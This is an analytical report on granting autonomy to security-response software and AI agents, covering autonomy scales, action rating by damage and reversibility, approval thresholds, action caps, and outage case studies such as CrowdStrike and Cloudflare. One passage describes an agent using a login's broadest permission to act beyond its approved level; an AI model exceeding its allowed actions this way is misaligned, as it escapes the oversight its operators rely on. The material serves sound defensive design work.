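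Sublime uses the framework to evaluate its own models and agents, and its buyer's guide rates those agents, so the company has an interest in how people read the scale. Still, Filar tells customers to start at Level 2 and not to rush, which is cautious advice from a vendor. His claim that a well-designed Level 2 system is always better than a poorly designed Level 4 system is plausible, but he gives no data for it.

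### The same number on different scales

Two papers from July 2026 add scales. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets a maximum level for each class of security action in each phase of a software system's life. *Separating Capability from Permission* rates how much accountability an organization will accept for an AI agent, regardless of what the agent can do. The table shows where each scale first lets software act without a person's approval.

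| Scale | Levels | First level without approval | What the software may do there | What receives the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsin and colleagues | 0–4 | 3, though one Level 2 example seems to allow it for ordinary machines | Defined tasks, with analysts handling exceptions | A SOC task or function |
| Zeltser | 0–4 | 3 | Actions within set limits | One kind of action in one workflow |
| Shuja | 0–5 | 3 for response actions | Low-risk actions within boundaries | A whole system |
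| Filar | 1–5 | 3 | Actions within boundaries, with later review | A product as a customer uses it |
| *Builder, Defender, Breaker* | 0–4 | 3 | Reversible actions with limited consequences | One class of action in one phase |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | 1–5 | 3 | Reversible actions, or actions with other safeguards | An AI application |

All six scales put the change at Level 3, but they agree less than that suggests. At Filar's Level 3, people review actions afterwards, which Zeltser reserves for L4. Zeltser's L3, where a person handles exceptions, looks more like Filar's Level 4, where oversight happens at the boundary of what the software may do. A vendor using Filar's scale and the manufacturer using Zeltser's could agree on "Level 3" and expect different people to be watching.

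Level 4 means different things on different scales. On the general scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the person at level 4 is an "approver" who resolves obstacles and can choose beforehand which actions need approval. At Level 4 of Mohsin and colleagues' scale, software contains a ransomware attack and starts recovery while analysts only audit. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) uses a scale modeled on SAE's levels of driving automation, on which Level 4 tools still need human oversight.

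*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a SOC agent, numbers its tiers in the opposite direction, so a higher number means less autonomy. Queries (Tier 1) run without approval, reversible containment (Tier 2) runs after a second agent checks the reasoning, and all other commands wait for an analyst.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run IT systems, ranks each system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. This is a better way to compare products because a buyer can ask any vendor what that action is, whatever scale the vendor uses.

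### One level for a whole SOC

Suppose the manufacturer's EDR quarantines known malware with only a later audit, isolates workstations on its own at night within limits, and proposes server isolations for approval, while people change firewall rules by hand. On Zeltser's scale, those are L4, L3, L2 and L0, so any single level for the SOC would be wrong for most of them. The survey's rule would pick the highest level. Shuja scores a system on four dimensions, including governance and the human role, and gives it the lowest of the four scores. The company could not tell from either result whether software may disconnect the production scheduler at 2 a.m.

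Shuja argues that buyers need a common scale to compare vendors, which is a reason to give each product a single level. Under his rule, however, a low level does not mean that a product never acts without approval. A system with the decision scope of L3 and the governance of L1 counts as L1, so a product rated L1 might act alone and be badly governed. A high level shows only that some actions run without approval.

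Separate levels take more work because the nine response actions described earlier, applied to workstations, servers, user accounts and factory machines, make 36 combinations. Many of them make no sense, such as deleting mail from a plant controller, and the company can require approval for the rest until someone makes a case for a change. Zeltser suggests starting with two or three workflows in which AI already acts or the team is considering letting it act.

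A level for one action on one class of system is much more useful, but it still leaves out the conditions. "Workstation isolation at L3" could mean one machine or 300, and the manufacturer might want L2 during the day and L3 at night for the same action. A complete permission would let the agent isolate up to five office workstations without approval between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. when a high-confidence alert fires. The company has to write out that rule anyway, and the level is shorthand for it.

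The tools also have to enforce the rule. According to Zeltser, few products that agents connect to can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run. An agent that uses one login for several workflows can also use that login's broadest permission in all of them. If the manufacturer's agent has a login that can isolate servers and nothing blocks that action, the agent can take it without approval, even if the table lists it as L2.

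### Whether the scales predict results

None of these scales comes with evidence that a given level leads to fewer successful intrusions or fewer mistaken responses. The seaport exercise did not compare levels, Shuja's percentages are proposals, and neither Zeltser nor Filar reports outcomes. Organizations therefore have to choose a level by reasoning about each action, and a vendor's rating cannot replace that reasoning.

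Older research on automation gives little reason to assume that the levels would predict results. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of levels based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want researchers to move from artificial experiments to the problems that designers of real systems face.

A direct test for security would run the same software on the same intrusions and harmless alerts, once with approval and once without. Researchers would count the machines the intruders reached and the healthy machines the software isolated. The test could use a simulated network like the seaport's, provided the defenders in both arrangements had equal practice.

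## Rating each response action by damage and ease of undoing

Without evidence that any autonomy level gives better results, the manufacturer has to judge each response action by what happens when it is wrong. Blast radius is how much of the business a wrong action would harm, from one user to all of it. Reversibility is whether somebody can undo the action faster than its damage spreads. Zeltser uses both to decide which actions need a person's approval.

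To rate blast radius, the company lists who and what depends on the target. For example, one accountant depends on the accounts workstation, and a whole factory depends on the production scheduler.

An action's reversibility depends partly on whether someone will undo it before it causes harm. Suppose software wrongly isolates both machines at 2:10 a.m., and releasing each takes one minute. The accountant arrives at eight, so the company has almost six hours to release that machine before it is needed. The factory has enough scheduled work to run until four. If every isolation pages the on-call lead, she can release both machines in time. If nobody checks until eight, the accountant loses a few minutes and the factory loses four hours of production.

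A mistake can also take effect days after the decision. According to Microsoft, if a device is offline when someone orders its isolation, Defender keeps trying for up to three days. A wrong isolation ordered on Saturday night could therefore take effect when the user opens their laptop on Monday morning, when nobody is watching for it.

Slankamenac told IT-Online that software should also have less authority to change who has access to what. An agent can revoke a permission it granted by mistake, but it can't undo what the recipient has already used that permission to do.

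### Five classes of action

Zeltser sorts everything an agent can do into five classes:

- Read: look up data such as logs, tickets or mailboxes. A wrong lookup changes nothing, though broad access can expose sensitive records.
- Write: change something that the agent can put back itself, for instance by disabling an account.
- Send: communicate with anyone outside the team that runs the agent. Nobody can unsend a message.
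- Spend: commit money, paid credits or cloud capacity. An agent can use up a budget before anyone looks.
- Delete: remove something, or destroy a state that only a saved copy or a rebuild can bring back.

All nine response actions are writes or deletes. An agent that isolates a workstation and also emails a supplier about it performs a write and a send. If the two have different autonomy levels, Zeltser applies the lower level to the combination.

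To tell a write from a delete, he lists every change the action makes in the system where the agent is working and asks whether the agent could undo each one in that same system, with the permissions it already has. If any change can't be undone this way, the action is a delete. Restoring from a backup or a quarantine store doesn't count, because somebody had to save that copy beforehand.

Isolating a machine is a write by this test, since the agent can reconnect it from the same EDR product. Stopping a program is a delete, because the program may start again but the data it held in memory is lost. Quarantining a file is also a delete, because the file can be restored only from the quarantine store, which the EDR product empties after a set number of days.

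Zeltser ignores the saved copy because, if safeguards could change an action's class, a team could relabel any dangerous action by adding a recovery step. The team's records would then no longer show what the agent may do, and the team would find this out when someone misconfigured the quarantine.

### Where practitioners would disagree

Many people who run antivirus software would object to calling quarantine a deletion, because a quarantined file is usually easy to restore. rfxn's *Action Tiers & Safety Gates*, which documents an AI agent that defends and cleans up web servers, is closer to Zeltser's view. Its operators must approve each quarantine individually, even though they can restore a file with one command. The agent may block a new internet address on its own, and the operator has 15 minutes to veto the block.

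The stricter treatment of files makes sense on a web server, where a suspicious file may be part of a customer's online shop. It makes less sense for an exact copy of known malware on an office laptop. A delete may still be suitable for automation, and Zeltser would allow the same delete at different levels of autonomy in different workflows. An agent could restart stuck services without approval, since nobody needs their memory, but need approval to stop suspicious programs, whose memory may be the only evidence.

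His second example conflicts with the need to stop password theft before anyone has time to approve the action. Losing some evidence is normally better than losing the passwords, and the company can limit how much evidence it loses. By default, rfxn's agent quickly records a program's command line, settings and open files before stopping it, although this doesn't save the contents of memory.

Isolation may deserve a worse rating than Zeltser gives it. Microsoft warns that machines behind some web proxies might not recover from isolation, and that machines behind a full VPN tunnel (a connection that carries all their traffic through the company) lose contact with the Defender service, so the agent can't release them. The fix in Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* is to copy a script to the machine and run it there as an administrator. By Zeltser's own test, isolating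 such a machine belongs in the same category as deletion. The manufacturer should isolate and release one machine of each kind before it gives the agent permission to isolate them.

Isolation also breaks open connections, so a half-finished file transfer may have to restart. Ending a user's sessions fails the test more clearly, because the agent can't sign the user back in, but it usually inconveniences the user for only a minute. So the classes help with setting permissions and spotting actions that can't be undone, but the company still has to rate the damage separately.

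### The nine actions rated

The times in the table are rough estimates for a company like the manufacturer, counted from when somebody notices the mistake. A domain controller is a server that checks logins for a whole Windows network. The classes of the last four actions depend on how a company carries them out, so the table classes the most common form of each.

| Action and class | What breaks if it is wrong | How to undo it, and how long that takes | Evidence it destroys | On a server, domain controller or executive's account |
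|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine (write) | One person cannot work, and open connections drop | Release it from the console in minutes, or visit the machine if it has lost contact | The intruder's live connections | A server takes its applications offline. Without a domain controller, a whole site may be unable to log in. An executive may miss a deadline. |
| Disable an account (write) | One person cannot sign in anywhere | Enable it again in minutes | Little, since login records remain | An account that programs use can stop several applications. Losing a domain controller's administrators may leave nobody to reverse the mistake. An executive may be unable to approve payments. |
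| End sessions (delete) | The user signs in again and may lose unsaved work | Nobody can restore the session, but a new login takes about a minute | The state of the intruder's session | A program may not log in again by itself. Administrators can lose their connection in the middle of a repair. |
| Block an address (write) | Nobody behind the firewall can reach that service | Remove the block in minutes | Traffic the team could have watched | Blocking a supplier's address can stop a server that exchanges orders with it. Blocking a domain controller's address stops logins. |
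| Stop a program (delete) | Users lose unsaved work | Restart it in seconds or minutes, without its old memory | The contents of memory | A database may need repair. Stopping the login program on a domain controller can force a restart. |
| Quarantine a file (delete) | Programs that need the file fail, on every machine that has it if the order is company-wide | Restore it in minutes, while the saved copy exists | The file itself, once the product deletes the copy | A missing shared file can stop an application for everyone who uses it. |
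| Delete mail (delete) | Recipients miss a message | Restore it in minutes from quarantine, in hours from backup, or never | The message that may have started the attack | A shared mailbox may lose customer orders. An executive may miss a legal notice. |
| Remove a firewall rule (delete) | An application loses a connection, perhaps only when a monthly job runs | Re-create it in minutes from a saved copy, or in hours without one | A record of what the rule allowed | Servers may stop exchanging data. A branch office may lose its domain controller. |
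| Shut down a site (delete) | Everyone and everything there stops | Hours to weeks | The memory of every machine that loses power | The shutdown includes all of them, and staff may need the domain controller to restart the rest. |

A company can improve some of these ratings. An agent can disable a firewall rule and leave it for an engineer to delete later, which makes the agent's step a write rather than a delete. It can quarantine suspicious mail and never purge it. Microsoft limits how long workstations stay automatically isolated, so a mistaken isolation ends even if nobody notices it. However, the time limit could also release an infected machine that nobody has investigated.

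Microsoft Defender's automatic containment of domain controllers blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic, so the servers can keep doing their job. Giving software a narrower action like this is usually better than debating whether it may isolate a domain controller completely, because full isolation would do great damage even when the alert is real.

*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a template for SOAR playbooks and AI agents, bars software from isolating servers on a do-not-isolate list. Software needs a person's approval to act on production machines or accounts with administrator rights, and management's approval to disable accounts on a list of executives.

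The executive list is the least convincing of these exceptions. Locking out the finance chief does damage, but so does an intruder who can approve payments as the finance chief. The company has to compare the two.

### When to act without waiting

Let p be the chance that an alert is real, C the cost of a wrong action, and L the loss that waiting for a person adds when the alert is real. If software acts at once, the company pays C whenever the alert is false, which averages (1 − p) × C. If it waits, the company loses L whenever the alert is real, which averages p × L. Acting at once is cheaper when

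(1 − p) × C < p × L

and that rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose wrongly isolating a workstation costs the manufacturer $200 in lost work and help-desk time, and waiting costs $100,000 when the alert is real. The confidence threshold for isolating the workstation is 200 / 100,200, or about 0.2%. If wrongly isolating the production scheduler costs $250,000 and waiting still costs $100,000, the threshold is 250,000 / 350,000, or about 71%. Software that is 50% confident an alert is real should isolate the workstation at once but ask a person before isolating the scheduler.

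If wrongly locking the finance chief's account costs $20,000 and waiting during a real compromise costs $500,000, locking it is justified once the probability of compromise exceeds about 4%. Putting the account on a protected list is therefore a mistake unless the company expects a wrong lockout to cost far more than $20,000.

A threshold of 0.2% would still be reckless as a general policy, because L must be an average over all real alerts of that kind. Most real alerts on workstations concern ordinary malware, and an eight-minute wait causes no loss. If only one real alert in 100 would lead to the $100,000 loss, L is $1,000 and the threshold rises to 17%.

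L also changes with the time of day. If the lead answers in eight minutes on a weekday and L falls to $20,000, the workstation's threshold is still only 1%, but the scheduler's rises to 93%. The case for isolating workstations automatically therefore holds even if the estimate of L is fairly bad, while the scheduler's threshold depends heavily on that estimate.

The formula also assumes that acting immediately prevents the whole loss. If the intruder already has the accountant's password and can use it elsewhere, isolating her workstation prevents only part of it, and L should be smaller.

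The value of waiting for approval also depends on how often the reviewer catches false alerts. If the lead catches only half of the false alerts she reviews and approves the rest, waiting saves half of C on average, and the scheduler's threshold falls from 71% to 56%. If she catches none, waiting has no value in this calculation, however much damage a mistaken action would do.

Another assumption is that, when the alert is real, isolating the scheduler causes the same loss whether software or the lead does it. That is true if she would have isolated it anyway, but she might have blocked one connection and kept the factory running. Software that can only isolate would then cause a large loss even when it correctly detects the intruder. Finally, the formula treats a small chance of a ruinous loss as equal to a certain loss of the same average size, but a small company may be unable to afford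 the ruinous loss.

### When the estimate of p is wrong

Security products often give an alert a confidence score, but using that score as p can lead to the wrong action if the score is too high. Suppose the software gives an alert on the scheduler 90%, but only 60% of such alerts are real. The software isolates the machine because the score is above the 71% threshold. The average loss from isolating is 40% of $250,000, or $100,000, while the average loss from waiting would have been 60% of $100,000, or $60,000. The overconfident score therefore costs the company an average of $40,000 per alert.

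On the workstation, the same error doesn't change the decision, since 60% is also far above the threshold. Overconfidence does the most harm on targets that are expensive to disrupt, where the manufacturer also has the least data to detect it. It can check a few hundred workstation alerts and count how many were real, but it might get only three alerts a year on the scheduler.

Microsoft says it maintains 99% precision for the verdicts that trigger its automatic isolation. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct, so it is the right kind of number for p. But this is Microsoft's own figure, and the announcement doesn't explain how the company measures it. The feature also covers only workstations, and their average doesn't transfer to servers, where administrators routinely run tools that look like an intruder's.

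"99% accurate" can also mean that a detector wrongly flags only 1% of harmless events, which is much less useful. If a server produces 10,000 unusual events in a year and ten are attacks, a detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 110 alerts. Only about 9% of those alerts are real, far below the scheduler's threshold.

### One bad rule and 2,000 workstations

The formula handles each alert separately, but one software error can cause many false alerts. If a new detection rule wrongly flags an ordinary program as malware, every machine that runs the program can raise the same false alert within minutes. Security software has caused mass failures of this kind.

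Suppose a bad rule isolates 2,000 of the manufacturer's workstations. At $200 each, the mistake would cost $400,000, but the real cost would be higher because the $200 assumes that someone releases each machine fairly quickly. Four help-desk workers, each spending five minutes per machine, would need almost 42 hours to release them all, which is more than five working days.

A script would be much faster. Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API* describes an interface that lets other software undo isolations, at up to 100 requests a minute and 1,500 an hour. A script written and tested beforehand could release 2,000 machines in a little over an hour. If one machine in ten had lost contact with Defender, staff would still have to run a release script by hand on those 200.

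An action cap, enforced outside the agent, limits how many systems the agent may affect in a given time. With a cap of five, the same bad rule isolates five workstations and costs $1,000. The other 1,995 requests wait for a person, who will probably notice that the number is unusual.

A cap on isolations is safer if it counts machines across all incidents and stays in force until a person resets it. Zeltser's sample limit for an agent that has earned more autonomy is five workstations per incident, but a bad rule could open a separate incident for each machine and never reach that limit. A cap of five an hour that resets itself would allow 70 isolations between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., at a cost of $14,000.

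A cap should also count the systems that depend on each machine. Isolating one server that hosts 30 virtual machines is one action but takes 31 systems offline. Microsoft advises containing no more than 100 devices at a time to avoid performance problems, so that advice is no substitute for a cap.

If an intruder reaches 50 workstations in ten minutes, software capped at five isolations leaves the other 45 connected until someone responds. The manufacturer could raise the cap for types of alert that have long been accurate, or let the software block connections between workstations after the fifth isolation, which slows the intruder without taking 45 people offline.

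### What shutting systems down cost Co-op and M&S

Shutting down a site or a large part of a network disrupts more than any other action on the list. Two British retailers, Co-op and Marks & Spencer (M&S), have published what it cost them. Criminals broke into both companies' systems in April 2025, and both companies took some of their own systems offline to contain the attacks.

Rob Elsey, Co-op's head of technology, described the company's response to a cyberattack in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), a record of a parliamentary hearing. The attackers impersonated an employee and got that person's account reset. They began misusing it about an hour later, and Co-op's defenses restricted it within minutes. Staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts, and they restricted remote access on Sunday, two days after the attack began.

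The following Thursday, software inside the network tried to contact an attacker's website. The defenses blocked the addresses, which were on a list of malicious ones. But machines were contacting websites 4,000 times a minute, and Elsey's team couldn't be sure the list was complete, so it cut all communication in that part of the network. The block lasted about a week while staff rebuilt roughly 40 key systems, and service returned after about 14 days. Shops, payments and online sales ran on separate parts of the network and stayed open.

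Co-op (2026) estimates that restricting its systems cost £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit, including £86 million in lost margin and £21 million in one-off costs. These figures were unaudited. The BBC's *Co-op says cyber-attack cost it £206m in lost sales* (2025) reported an earlier estimate of at least £206 million in lost revenue for the first half of the year.

M&S noticed its intruders later. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that they got in on April 17 and the company realized this on April 19. M&S shut down systems as part of its defense, and Norman said that restoring them safely was very difficult. He estimated that the attack cost £300 million in profit before insurance, and that each week without online sales cost about £10 million. The BBC reports that online sales stopped for six weeks, so on Norman's figures the online shutdown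 accounts for only about £60 million of the total.

Much of the rest came from disrupted stock. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) describe food waste and forced discounts on seasonal clothing. Operating profit in fashion, home and beauty fell from £478.0 million to £213.4 million. Adjusted group profit before tax fell by about £210 million, even after £100 million in insurance payments, and M&S separately reported another £131.3 million in incident costs. Other changes in the business also affected profit, so the fall is only a rough check on Norman's estimate.

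Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* cites consumer data showing that average daily spending fell 22% at M&S while its online shop was closed, and 11% at Co-op over the first 30 days. The BBC attributes Co-op's faster recovery to earlier detection. That is plausible, but M&S also made a third of its clothing and home sales online, and its older, interconnected systems were harder to separate.

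These sums are a poor estimate of C, the cost of a wrong shutdown. Both companies spent weeks rebuilding because the intruders were real. After a false alarm, Co-op could have checked its systems and reopened sooner. M&S's figures also combine the cost of the shutdown with the damage the attackers did.

The shutdowns may also have prevented worse damage. People who claimed to be the attackers told the BBC that Co-op disconnected just in time to stop them from deploying ransomware, and Co-op agrees that it prevented this. But the same people claimed to have been inside Co-op's systems long before it noticed, which conflicts with Elsey's account, so their claims are weak evidence.

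Co-op's defenses restricted an account and blocked addresses automatically, while people decided to cut off part of the network six days after the first alert. Waiting briefly for a person to make a decision that large usually adds little to the loss. If a false shutdown would cost £5 million and waiting half an hour would add £1 million to the loss from a real attack, software should shut down the site without waiting only when the probability of a real attack is above 83%. A company that shuts down a site once in ten years has too few cases to measure whether its software estimates that probability accurately.

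Preparation can reduce C more reliably than better software can raise p. Co-op's separate network zones kept its shops trading, and M&S's general counsel, Nick Folland, advised other companies to make sure they can operate with pen and paper. For the manufacturer, printing the production schedule for the next two shifts would greatly reduce the cost of isolating the scheduler by mistake. If that cut C from $250,000 to $25,000, the threshold for isolating the scheduler would fall from 71% to 20%.

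## Outages caused by security software acting on its own

The bad rule that isolated 2,000 of the manufacturer's workstations was hypothetical, but real mistakes by security software have disabled far more machines. In some of these outages, the software mistook something harmless for something malicious and acted on it wherever it appeared. In others, a security company sent a defective file to every machine at once, and the software that read the file crashed. In one, an employee chose a far too broad response action, and the company's tool carried it out. The cause affects which limits would help, since a cap on isolations would not prevent a defective file from crashing computers.

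### Wrong verdicts carried out everywhere

On April 21, 2010, McAfee released an update to the virus definitions its antivirus software uses to recognize malicious files. The update caused the software to misidentify svchost.exe, a program Windows needs to run many of its own services, as a virus. The error occurred on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, according to *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. McAfee's software quarantined or deleted the program, and the machines then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections.

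McAfee refused to say how many machines it had disabled. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reports the company's claim that the error affected less than half of one percent of its business customers, and outside guesses of up to 300,000 machines. It also cites an estimate of 30 minutes' manual work per machine. If both outside figures are right, the repairs took up to 150,000 hours.

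Many companies distributed McAfee's updates with its central management tool, ePolicy Orchestrator. Bruneau (2010) wrote in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, a same-day report for SANS, that the tool seemed to have spread the bad file faster. The tool couldn't repair the broken machines or restore the files quarantined on them, because those machines were off the network. Staff had to go to each one, start it in safe mode (a minimal version of Windows) and copy in a correction. Some networks had thousands of machines down, and some organizations closed for business until they had fixed them.

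*Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), by an administrator whose organization had thousands of broken computers, summarizes a McAfee engineer's explanation of why the tests missed the error. A colleague had changed the test environment to match a government customer's, and nobody changed it back. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Apologizes for Win XP Antivirus Meltdown* quotes the company's plan for a list of critical system files to protect from such errors. Such a list would probably have prevented this outage, since svchost.exe is one of the most obvious files to include.

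Microsoft Defender made a similar mistake with less important files on January 13, 2023. One of its rules stops Office macros, small programs inside documents, from using certain Windows functions. After an update, the rule began to match ordinary shortcuts, the icons people click to open programs, and Defender deleted them. The reseller AppRiver (2023) put the start at 08:51 UTC. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), on Microsoft's blog, gave no total for the affected devices.

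Only customers who ran the rule in block mode lost files. Audit mode records what the rule would have blocked and changes nothing, so it would have contained the error, but only for a company that switched back to it whenever the rule changed, and this change arrived in a routine update.

Microsoft's corrected update stopped the deletions but didn't restore the deleted shortcuts. The company published a script that recreated them for many common programs, partly from snapshots that Windows had saved. It was still improving the script ten days later. If Defender had quarantined the shortcuts instead of deleting them, staff could have restored the originals.

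The third case involved Entra ID, the Microsoft service that many companies use for staff logins. In April 2025, it locked out users whose passwords it wrongly reported as leaked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) quotes the explanation Microsoft's support staff gave customers. Microsoft had found that it was storing some users' refresh tokens, the digital passes that keep people signed in, and cancelled them as a precaution. The cancellation accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised, and those alerts led to the lockouts.

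Microsoft did not say how many accounts were locked, only that it had stored tokens for a "small percentage" of users. Wancore relays two unverified claims from Reddit. One administrator reported that about a third of the company's accounts were locked, and a security provider reported more than 20,000 notifications overnight, though a notification is not necessarily a lockout. The date is also uncertain. Microsoft said the alerts went out on April 20, but the audit log in Office 365 for IT Pros shows the action at 05:01 UTC on April 19.

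Lockouts were quick to undo. Users could reset their own passwords, and according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025), administrators could mark users as safe. A cap on lockouts from one type of alert would have contained the damage. Requiring a second sign of compromise would have too, since the locked accounts that Wancore describes showed no suspicious logins. That requirement would delay the response to a real leak, but the delay does little harm when a stolen password is useless without a second login step.

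### Defective files sent to every machine

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows machines a small file that described suspicious behavior for its EDR software to look for. The file called for 21 pieces of information about an event, but the software supplied a list of only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory outside the list. This crashed Windows because part of the software runs in the operating system's core. The software hadn't misjudged or isolated anything.

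CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the file got through testing. Earlier files of the same type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it, and several had worked without trouble. The program that checks files before release was also written on the assumption that all 21 values would be supplied.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which helped only machines that had not yet received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the repair as starting each machine in safe mode and deleting the file. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), automated repair began on July 22, and about 99% of its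 Windows installations were back online by July 29. The outage led to lawsuits.

Customers could already choose to run a version of the EDR software one or two releases old, but they had no such control over these files, so a company running an older version could still receive the bad one. CrowdStrike has since begun to release files to successively larger groups of machines, pausing between groups to watch for crashes, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. If the first group had been 1% of the machines that crashed, the outage would have hit 85,000 computers. Testing the file on a few machines might have been enough to catch the problem, because the crash came as soon as Windows reported the next event of the relevant kind.

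On November 18, 2025, a file from a security product took down much of Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies' sites and blocks attacks on them. Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses the file to judge whether a visitor is a person or a program, and software rebuilds it every five minutes and sends it to every machine on the network. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to a database's permissions added duplicate entries that doubled the file's size. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that handles traffic, causing that software to fail, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

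The failures began at 11:20 UTC. Core traffic was mostly back by 14:30, and everything worked again by 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a later plan to prevent such outages, puts the main outage at about two hours and ten minutes, an hour less than the time from 11:20 to 14:30. Staff lost time because only part of the database produced bad files at first, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered. They suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, happened to go down too.

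The defective file that caused an outage on some Cloudflare machines did not crash those running its older traffic software. Instead, the older software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, and customers who used the score to block bots turned away real people.

Cloudflare had another outage on December 5, this time while protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) says its engineers gradually released a change that let its firewall inspect larger requests. When they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size, they turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered a bug that had been in the code for years.

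The outage lasted from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. According to the postmortem, it hit customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, while *Code Orange* gives 28% of applications, a different measure. Cloudflare rolled out the urgent change in stages but made the trivial one all at once, because the system for switching things off couldn't stage changes. The engineers followed a standard procedure, but nobody had ever used it to switch off that kind of rule.

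### A block that was too broad

An employee, not software, chose the action that disabled Cloudflare's R2 storage service on February 6, 2025. The employee was handling a routine report about a phishing site hosted on R2 and, instead of blocking that site, disabled the gateway that all customers use to reach their stored files. Every request to R2 failed for 59 minutes, and several other Cloudflare services that depend on it failed too.

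Cloudflare (2025) blames its tools more than the operator's training. The abuse-handling system accepted the operator's order because it didn't identify the gateway as Cloudflare's own. A list of protected internal services would have prevented this, and Cloudflare has since blocked such actions on internal accounts. It also planned to require a second person to approve any action its system doesn't recommend.

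Staff found the cause at 08:42, 28 minutes after the failures began. At 08:46 they tried to undo the order, but the administration tool relied on R2 and was also down. A team with deeper access had to restore the gateway. Service returned at 09:13, so more than half of the outage came after staff had found the cause.

No stored files were lost, but some customers lost logs, which security teams use as evidence. Up to 13.6% of the logs being delivered to R2 were lost.

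### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. Some commentators blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. The best-known of these flaws are PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that organizations around the world rushed to fix PHP2Shell on October 21, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged them to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline. Banks, airlines and government services were among those disrupted.

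Taking a website offline until someone fixes it is a form of containment, and people chose to do this on October 21. There is much less evidence that similar repairs caused the November outages. Mother Jones reports that officials have publicly tied only the NSA's outage, in an internal communications system, to fixing a flaw found with AI. JPMorgan blamed a software bug in its own hardware, Microsoft blamed an earlier network upgrade, and the FAA described a flood of data from routers in Texas and Arkansas but hasn't announced an underlying cause. The Cato Institute, a think tank, attributes the banks' outages to security patches as well, which doesn't match JPMorgan's explanation.

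The week may also have been less unusual than it looked. Rob Karas of CISA told a conference that his team had compared outages that week with the previous 52 weeks and found them up "a little bit", according to MeriTalk (2026). But his comparison is of the number of outages, so a four-hour halt to flights across the country counts the same as a small failure. None of these companies described security software that acted without a person.

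### Have language-model agents caused such an outage?

There appears to be no public case of a language-model agent causing a large outage through a response action. This is only weak evidence that agents are safe, because few companies have let them act without approval, and nobody publishes how many actions they take. Without that number, their failure rate can't be calculated and compared with that of older software.

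Smaller failures could also stay private. The McAfee and CrowdStrike outages became public within hours because they hit thousands of organizations at once. If an agent isolated 300 machines at one manufacturer, the company might tell customers only that it had a technical problem. An agent failure as large as CrowdStrike's would be hard to hide, so the absence of public reports suggests that none has happened.

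The older cases are still relevant to agents because their damage came mainly from how many systems they affected. A vendor would create similar conditions by changing the model or instructions behind thousands of customers' agents on the same day. A manufacturer buying an agent should therefore ask whether it can delay such changes, as CrowdStrike's customers now can with detection files.

### Which limits would have helped

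The table compares four limits across the seven outages. Its judgements are estimates, because no company reran its outage with a different safeguard.

| Outage | Staged rollout | Action cap or automatic stop | List of protected targets | Recovery that doesn't need the failed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | Yes | Difficult, because each machine quarantined its own file | Yes | Yes, it would have saved much manual work |
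| Defender, 2023 | Yes | Difficult, because each machine deleted its own files | Unlikely, since there are too many shortcuts to list | Little, since the machines still worked |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes | A cap, no. A stop triggered by crashes, yes | No | Yes |
| Cloudflare storage, February 2025 | No, one order disabled the service | No, it was a single action | Yes | Yes |
| Entra ID, April 2025 | Probably | Yes | Only for the listed accounts | Little, since users could reset passwords |
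| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Yes | A cap, no. A stop triggered by errors, yes | No | Yes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Yes | A cap, no. A stop triggered by errors, yes | No | Yes |

Staged rollout would have helped most often. An action cap, the obvious defense against an agent that isolates too many machines, would have helped least, because a cap works only if every action passes through one place that can count it. The manufacturer's agent orders isolations through the EDR console, so the console or a service in front of it can enforce a cap of five. An antivirus program that quarantines a file on its own machine does so without a central check, so 4,000 copies can each wrongly quarantine the same file.

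### Releasing changes in stages

If the manufacturer sent a faulty update like McAfee's to all 4,000 workstations at once, repairs at 30 minutes each would take 2,000 hours. If it sent the update first to 40 workstations, including at least one of every common type, repairs would take 20 hours. The company could then wait an hour, continue with 400 machines, and update the servers and the factory last.

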